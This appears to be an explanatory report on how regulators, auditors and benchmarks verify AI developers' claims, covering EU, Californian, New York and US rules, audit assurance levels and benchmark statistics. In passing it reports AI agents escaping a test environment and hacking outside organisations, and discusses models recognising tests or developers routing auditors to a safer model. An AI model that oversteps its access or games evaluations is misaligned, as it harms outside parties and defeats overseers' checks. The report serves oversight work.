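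The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI about an agent that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the AI Office sent its requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission again asked both companies for more detail. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

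Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this exception applies to an agent that escaped during testing. The Commission could reply that the Code, at least, covers incidents throughout a model's life.

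A request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back the steps that can follow such a request, from evaluations to market withdrawal and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about things such as computing use and test results. That capacity is limited. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

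### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. The statute defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage in certain ways, such as through a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

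When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report covering basics such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years.

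Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. European rules focus on models that reach the market, so they may not cover this internal use. But the statute gives the office no power to test the models.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident is narrower than Europe's. A hack that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe is reportable mainly if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore have to report a cyberattack to the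 EU within five days but not have to report it to California.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $300 million.

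New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and bars them from misleading the public about these documents. It is stricter than SB 53 on timing, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

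### A developer accused of breaking its own framework

SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

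OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and expert reviewers had found no such autonomy in the model, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

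The group could make its case from two documents OpenAI had published, the framework and the model's system card. Without a duty to publish, the discrepancy might have gone unnoticed outside the company. But published documents can't settle whether OpenAI's defence holds, because it depends partly on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence and partly on a finding about capability. OpenAI based that finding on indirect tests because it had no definitive measure of autonomy. An investigator would want the transcripts of those tests and any internal messages that show how staff understood the sentence before the release.

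The case also exposes a weakness in the statute. Each developer writes the framework it must obey, and a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. Large developers must publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. This limits quiet rewriting, but it doesn't stop them from writing a vague framework at the start.

### Claims made to investors

US securities law regulates what an AI company tells investors, but doesn't require it to file test results. The regulated statements include the annual and quarterly reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Chief executives and finance chiefs certify those reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one.

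A false statement breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it is material. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size, but it set no numerical threshold. If a company sees a 10% chance that regulators will withdraw a model that earns half its revenue, the expected loss is 5% of revenue. Many investors would want to know about that risk, even though withdrawal is unlikely.

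A statement can also mislead by being half true. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, but that omitting a fact can if the omission makes an existing statement misleading. An AI company may therefore be free to say nothing about its model's error rate, but it could violate the rule if it announces that the model passed a safety test without mentioning that it passed on the twentieth attempt.

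"AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product uses or what that AI does. Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC found in a March 2024 order that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used client data in this way or built an algorithm to do so, but it kept making similar claims until 2023. It paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

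Presto Automation, then listed on Nasdaq, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but the SEC found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC also found that Presto had for a time not disclosed that another company owned and ran the speech technology it used. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no penalty, taking into account Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

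Neither case required anyone to measure a model's capability. Delphia's own staff could say that the algorithm did not exist, and Presto had people taking orders that its AI was supposed to handle. The SEC would find it much harder to challenge a claim such as "safe for clinical use," because the answer would depend on the choice of test and the company could defend the claim as an honest opinion.

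### Access before release in the United States

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials can therefore examine the model as well as the developer's account of it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but concludes that it creates a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

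Little of this reaches the public. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the tests bring out what a model can do, or what result would lead officials to object. Without those details, a developer's announcement that its model "went through government testing" has little weight, because a model with alarming results could also have gone through it.

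The government can also act without the developer's consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The withdrawal is weak evidence of any particular capability, because the dates do not show what evidence the department had. Anthropic may have added safeguards or accepted conditions in those 19 days, or officials may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

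Export-control law makes it easy to keep such evidence secret. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, and the statute protects much of the information the department gathers from disclosure. The statute also exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review of agency actions. That kind of review forced the Department of War to reveal how little evidence it had against Anthropic. A company can still bring a constitutional claim.

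### Evidence or a summary of it

The table compares what each regulator receives.

| Regime | What arrives without a specific request | What officials can obtain by asking | Cost of a false or missing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | From signatories, test results with a few samples of raw output, and incident reports | Technical documentation, more samples, and the model itself, including its weights | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
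| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and summaries, confidential summaries on internal use, and incident reports | Documents and testimony, if the Attorney General investigates or sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | Documents and testimony, if the Attorney General investigates or sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
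| US securities law | The company's certified account of its business | Documents and sworn testimony under subpoena | Civil penalties, and prison for wilful fraud |
| US pre-release access | The model, if the developer takes part | Undisclosed | The order makes taking part voluntary |

California and New York receive the developer's summary. The EU receives a summary with a small sample of the evidence, and can demand the rest. The US government gets the best evidence, a working model before release, but nobody outside the government can check its conclusions.

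A summary is still useful if lying in it is risky. Developers have a reason to describe a model accurately if officials may later run it themselves, even if officials seldom do. This deterrent depends on the size of the fine and the chance of detection. If officials would catch a false statement one time in a hundred, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $10,000, which is trivial compared with the revenue from a major release. At the same detection rate, a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €6 million. Hiring enough staff to raise that rate may do more to keep developers honest than asking them for longer filings.

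### Could operating logs support a legal finding?

Test results describe what a model might do. To find out what a system did during an incident, a regulator would naturally check its operating logs, which record its actions automatically. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that ordinary logs are often not enough to settle the legal question, even when nobody has tampered with them.

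He starts by defining when a record is enough to answer a question. Let *D* be a yes-or-no question of fact about particular events, and *E* the record. The record is enough to answer *D* only if there is some procedure *f* for which *f*(*E*) is the right answer in every case within the question's scope. No such procedure can exist if two of those cases would leave identical records but have different answers.

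Janssen's main example involves two AI agents at a financial firm. Agent A is allowed to read confidential files about a planned takeover, and Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. One morning A opens a file and B sends a message. The firm has broken the law only if information from the file reached the message. A log that records each action, its time and whether the agent had permission would look the same whether or not that happened.

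He concludes that a record needs two further features. It must classify events in legal terms, marking the file as confidential and the trading desk as barred from receiving it. It must also record the relation on which the answer depends, which here is whether the message drew on the file. Other questions may depend on authority or timing. For example, a log may show that an agent used a password but not whether a manager had already withdrawn the agent's permission. The same gap could affect an inquiry into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, since whether access was "unauthorised" depends on who had allowed what.

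The argument implies that a tamper-proof log is not enough. Tamper-proofing helps authenticate a record by showing that nobody altered it, but an authentic record can still lack the fact that matters. Janssen also accepts that his two features don't guarantee the truth, since a company could mislabel its files or leave events out.

A record without these features can sometimes establish a finding, although Janssen claims it can only raise a suspicion. Courts don't require a procedure that is right in every case. Suppose agent B normally writes to the trading desk once an hour at a random moment, and this time wrote within a minute of A opening the file. Chance would produce that timing about one time in 60. If a leak would produce it half the time, the likelihood ratio is 30. An investigator who began at even odds would now be about 97% sure of a leak, which easily meets the preponderance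 standard. One who began at odds of 1 to 100 would be only 23% sure. Ordinary logs can therefore support a finding when there is other evidence, such as a suspicious trade an hour later. They are useless where Janssen's strict condition holds and the log would be equally probable with or without a leak.

Janssen has designed an experiment to test his claim but has not reported any results. Three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, one from a plain log, one from a log that also traces where information came from, and one from a log with both of his features. If the first panel did as well on the relational questions as the third, his criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The criterion covers only questions about particular events, not whether a model is biased or unreliable in general, which would take statistics from many runs.

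The AI Act requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as certain tools that police use to identify people. Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, proposes that courts treat a missing log from such a system as a break in the chain of custody, the documented history of a piece of evidence between its collection and the trial. This would give operators a strong reason to keep logs, though a court would still need to ask whether the missing entries could have affected the result. The logging duty has not yet begun. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the high-risk rules, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Someone harmed by one of these systems before the rules apply may find that the operator kept no usable log.

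## What makes an audit finding reliable?

In an audit, a qualified person systematically checks whether a company's claims are accurate or its practices meet a standard. The auditor starts with the developer's filings and tries to establish whether they are true. If a log is missing, the auditor has to work out which conclusions the remaining records can still support.

### From a claim to an opinion

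An auditor needs criteria for judging a developer's claim, and both sides should agree on them in writing before seeing the results. Suppose a developer claims that every model it released in 2026 had first passed the company's cybersecurity tests. The two sides need to decide whether giving a model to staff counts as a release, and whether an update to an old model needs a new test. If the company decides after seeing the results, it can make the claim true by choosing convenient answers.

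The auditor then gathers evidence, such as test records, approvals and interviews, and may rerun some of the tests. There has to be enough evidence (auditors call this "sufficient"), and it has to be relevant and come from a reliable source ("appropriate"). A thousand approval forms are not appropriate evidence if staff could have backdated them. Rerunning one test gives the auditor reliable evidence, but not enough to support a claim about a whole year.

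If a company lists 200 releases and the auditor finds a passing test for each of 60 chosen at random, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the listed releases lack one. The sample provides no evidence about releases missing from the list. To find those, the auditor has to start from records that the safety team doesn't write, such as server logs of which models answered customers, and trace each model back to a test.

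Financial auditors report their result as an opinion, which is clean if the evidence supports the claim, qualified if it does so with a stated exception, and adverse if the claim is wrong in ways that affect the whole picture. If they can't get enough evidence, they may decline to give an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. It cites two financial auditing standards as precedent, but under those standards an auditor who lacks evidence should qualify or withhold the opinion, not assume the worst.

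### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also have to decide how much evidence to gather. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, describes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then states that the claim is accurate in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often relying on questions to staff and a check that the figures make sense together. The auditor then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim was materially wrong.

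A clean report can be much stronger evidence from a reasonable assurance engagement than from a limited one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limited engagement catches a false claim 40% of the time, a reasonable one catches it 95% of the time, and neither ever rejects a true claim. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, at the limited level and 1/0.05, or 20, at the reasonable level. A reader who started at even odds would be 63% sure of the claim after a clean limited assurance report and 95% sure after a clean reasonable assurance report.

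### Four levels for AI developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies whose models are within about a year of the best available. The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, and white-box access includes the weights and all the activations.

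| Level and duration | Access | Methods | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus chains of thought; some internal documents and written assurances from managers | The auditor's own tests, limited attacks on the safeguards, a few interviews | Some honest errors; whether serious safety work exists | Most deliberate deception; problems outside the audited system |
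| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with safeguards removable; samples of logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in unsampled areas, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
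| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; detailed records of computing use | Continuous monitoring, and freedom to examine any area | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Full knowledge of systems, hardware and management | Checks designed to defeat active cheating, including cryptographic records | Deliberate deception, including hidden models | New evasion techniques, compromised chips, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

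The proposal's summary describes AAL-4 as able to rule out significant deception, but the detailed description, which is safer to rely on, lists ways deception could still succeed.

Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice of the time as AAL-1. One of their first examples is a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, while the two highest levels still needed research and pilot projects.

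The proposal equates AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, which seems generous. Auditors at that level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, while a financial auditor giving reasonable assurance has to look for material fraud as well as honest mistakes, even though financial auditors often miss fraud.

A finding can also be correct about what the auditor examined but misleading about the company. A developer may control its main chatbot well while its staff use a less restricted model internally. A model may become riskier after the audit, for example when the developer gives it access to email. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the model version, safety settings and other conditions it depends on, and to lapse when any of them changes materially.

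### How Volkswagen deceived its testers

Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests is the best-known case of a company deceiving its testers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for governments to approve frontier AI before its release, uses it as a warning. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen put such software in 11 million vehicles and gave regulators false or incomplete explanations when they asked about the discrepancy.

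The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but a car with the software was as likely to pass as a clean one. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a hundred more passes on the same test would have added almost no evidence that a car was clean. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the problem with a different kind of test, for which they fitted cars with portable instruments in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads.

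An AI developer could do something similar by sending an auditor's requests to a more cautious model than the one customers get. An AAL-1 audit that used only the access the developer set up would probably miss this. An auditor could look for it by also opening an ordinary customer account under another name and comparing the answers. A model that recognises tests by itself is harder to deal with, because no engineer has written cheating software for the auditor to find.

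### New York City's bias audits

An audit is much easier if the question is narrow and the law specifies the method. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The main figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another:

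impact ratio = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

The law requires the employer to publish this ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so a rejected applicant might still find it useful in a lawsuit under other laws.

Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, and in most AI audits that agreement isn't assured. But the ratio measures very little. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that chose at random from a large pool of applicants would score close to 1.

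Findings from small samples are also less reliable because chance affects them more. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a selection-rate ratio of 0.60 runs from about 0.42 to 0.86. If the tool had selected 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from the other, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from about 0.19 to 1.86, which is compatible with bias against either group.

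The law also relies on employers to disclose that they use such a tool. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and compliance reviews. The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). An outsider often can't confirm a violation, because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may simply not use a covered tool. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to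 most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale, often involves no outsider. For most high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Article 43 of the Act lets providers of loan and benefits systems assess themselves, although *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes the assessment of these systems as external.

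The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied official EU standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise the assessment must involve a notified body, an organisation approved for this work by a national authority. If the police, immigration authorities or an EU institution will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

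AI in a product that has its own EU safety law, such as a lift, goes through that law's procedure, which may or may not require an outside body. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. These duties begin with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models have the documentation duties instead of conformity assessment.

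A self-assessment is a statement for which the developer is legally liable, so it deserves more weight than an advertisement but less than an independent test. Brundage and colleagues argue that CE marking works partly because regulators spot-check products and can order recalls. They also describe the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the manufacturer, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes killed 346 people after Boeing itself had certified 96% of the plane's parts.

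### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Hiring an outside auditor helps only if the auditor can report bad results without losing income it depends on. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting. After that scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but no equivalent body oversees AI evaluators.

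Evaluators get their money mainly from philanthropy and from the developers themselves. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, negotiates a confidential contract, and can influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what the evaluator may publish. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only part of the pressure to be lenient, because an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model.

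Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to have no direct stake in the companies they audit, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay for audits, but don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well each works.

Some of the best evidence on what makes audits reliable comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment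 changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone.

An otherwise good audit can mislead if the company controls whether it is published. Suppose a careless company has a 30% chance of passing any one audit. If it commissions three independent audits and publishes only the best, it has a 66% chance of having a pass to show. The remedy is to announce each audit before it starts and publish at least a summary whatever the result. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor confirm that the summary is fair, while the company's board, and sometimes regulators, see the full report.

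The people proposing these rules would benefit from more demand for audits, so someone without that interest should check their estimates of cost and feasibility. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier audits. His *The Launch of AVERI* lists an AI insurance company among AVERI's funders, and several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that test models.

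### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. By 2 October, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) had reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

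On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In an open letter, the three said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged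 open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules protect. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy in force and the terms of METR's engagement.

Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less. Boeing's internal surveys showed a similar problem. Among the employees who represented the aviation regulator inside the company, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. An audit contract can reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance what staff may share, giving them a confidential channel to the auditor and banning retaliation.

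### Objections to auditing AI developers

Audits are inexpensive relative to the largest developers' revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.01% of that amount. A start-up might drop a product rather than pay for an audit, which is a reason to match the level of the audit to the risk.

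Time may be a bigger problem, because a developer can change a model several times during an audit that lasts months. The proposed solution is to review things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year and to monitor the models automatically. Much of the technology for this monitoring still has to be developed.

Developers also worry that audits will expose their secrets. To reduce that risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or laptops, and several auditors can each see only part of the sensitive material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software and secure hardware that let an outsider evaluate a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. The comparison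 is imperfect because someone who steals a model's weights gets a working product.

Qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and Kahn notes that developers often hire them away with high-paying offers. Brundage proposes building teams from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. This should work well for checking records and security, but it is less convincing for judging whether a test brought out everything a model can do, because the people with the most practice at that often work for the developers or own shares in them.

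The last objection is that audits create false comfort. Many people believe a clean financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its assurance level, its scope and what the auditor left out. That would help people who read the report, but many customers will see only the word "audited". A New York employer can truthfully advertise that an independent auditor has checked its hiring tool for bias, even if the auditor found an impact ratio of 0.60.

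## What does a published benchmark score prove?

People usually see a benchmark score, like the word "audited", without the conditions behind it. In 2026 the testing company Vals AI published two scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model ranked second with one score, 93.18%, and 94th with the other, 55.56%. Both scores were correct, but they treated blocked questions differently. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards stopped many science questions from reaching Fable 5. For the higher score, Vals sent the blocked questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and for the lower score it counted them as failures. The gap implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions.

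A customer can expect roughly the higher score with the same fallback turned on, and roughly the lower score without it. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 itself would have answered the blocked questions.

### Details that make a score checkable

An outsider who wants to check a score needs at least these details:

| Detail | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and safeguards | One name can cover a configuration that answers biology questions and another that refuses them |
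| Prompts | Worked examples, or an instruction to reason first, can raise accuracy |
| Tools | Web search may find the answer itself |
| Computing budget | A model that runs out of time or tokens fails tasks it could have finished |
| Number of attempts | A model that solves a task in 40% of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 92% of the time |
| Grader | Strict tests can fail right answers, and a lenient judge can pass wrong ones |
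| Items dropped | 300 right answers to 500 questions is 60%, but leaving out 40 refusals makes it 65% |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) covers most of this list and adds the origin of the questions and the statistical analysis. It is presented as a description of existing practice, so nobody breaks a rule by leaving something out. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is more demanding and calls for developers to state which version they tested, which safeguards were active and how many times they ran the test. Information about safeguards would have explained the two Fable 5 scores.

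Recent announcements disclose much less. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models and reported scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest at 75.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 67.4%. Each company assembled its comparison table from its own runs, public leaderboards and figures that rivals had published, so the four scores are not results from one experiment, as *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out. For another benchmark, OpenAI's table repeats a row of four Anthropic figures to the decimal place, a match that separate runs would be very unlikely to produce.

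Quoting a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match. But a company may tune the setup for its new model and compare the result with rivals' older scores from a weaker setup. This matters most on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools to work through a long task, because the score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls when it may retry. Marie cites research in which a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points with no change to the model's weights.

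Some announcements include useful details. OpenAI gives the time per task alongside GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and that Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos. Most customers can use only Fable, so they need to know which of the two a score belongs to.

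### How large a lead has to be

Even with every detail disclosed, a score depends partly on luck. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

A score of 65% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/500), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 61% to 69%.

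A two-point lead on such a test may therefore be chance. If two equally good models each answered their own random set of 500 questions, their scores would differ by two points or more about half the time. Models normally answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise because hard questions lower both scores. Suppose two models differ on 50 of the 500 questions, and one gets 30 of those right and the other 20. The first model leads by two points, but a fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

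A reader needs the results for each question to work this out, and announcements rarely include them. The calculation also covers only random error. A faulty grader or a better harness could move a score by ten points, and adding questions of the same kind would not reveal the change.

### Accuracy on one test and on all similar questions

Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, distinguish two things a score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough to tell which model did better on a particular exam, but a hospital choosing a model for next year's questions needs to know its generalised accuracy.

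The two have different standard errors. Let *W* be the average variance in a model's results when it answers the same question repeatedly, *B* the variance between questions, and *k* the number of runs. Then:

standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W/(nk))

standard error of generalised accuracy = √((B + W/k)/n)

Suppose a model always gets 250 of the 500 questions right, always gets 100 wrong and gets the other 150 right half the time, for an average of 65%. After one run, the standard error is 1.2 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.1 for generalised accuracy. After ten runs, these fall to 0.4 and 1.8 points. Rerunning the test makes the estimate of accuracy on these questions much more precise, but it only slightly improves the estimate for other questions, which mainly depends on how many questions the test includes.

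Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions) but not in generalised accuracy (accuracy across the wider set of similar questions). A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model beat a rival on GPQA Diamond without giving customers good evidence that the model is better at graduate-level science.

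The team also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. It gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower margins of error, but required more assumptions about the data. It also showed differences that an average hides. According to NIST's *New Report*, a set of the models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid, but their results on any one table question were more consistent from run to run. Asking a table question twice is therefore a weaker check on the answer, because a model that gets it wrong once tends to get it wrong again.

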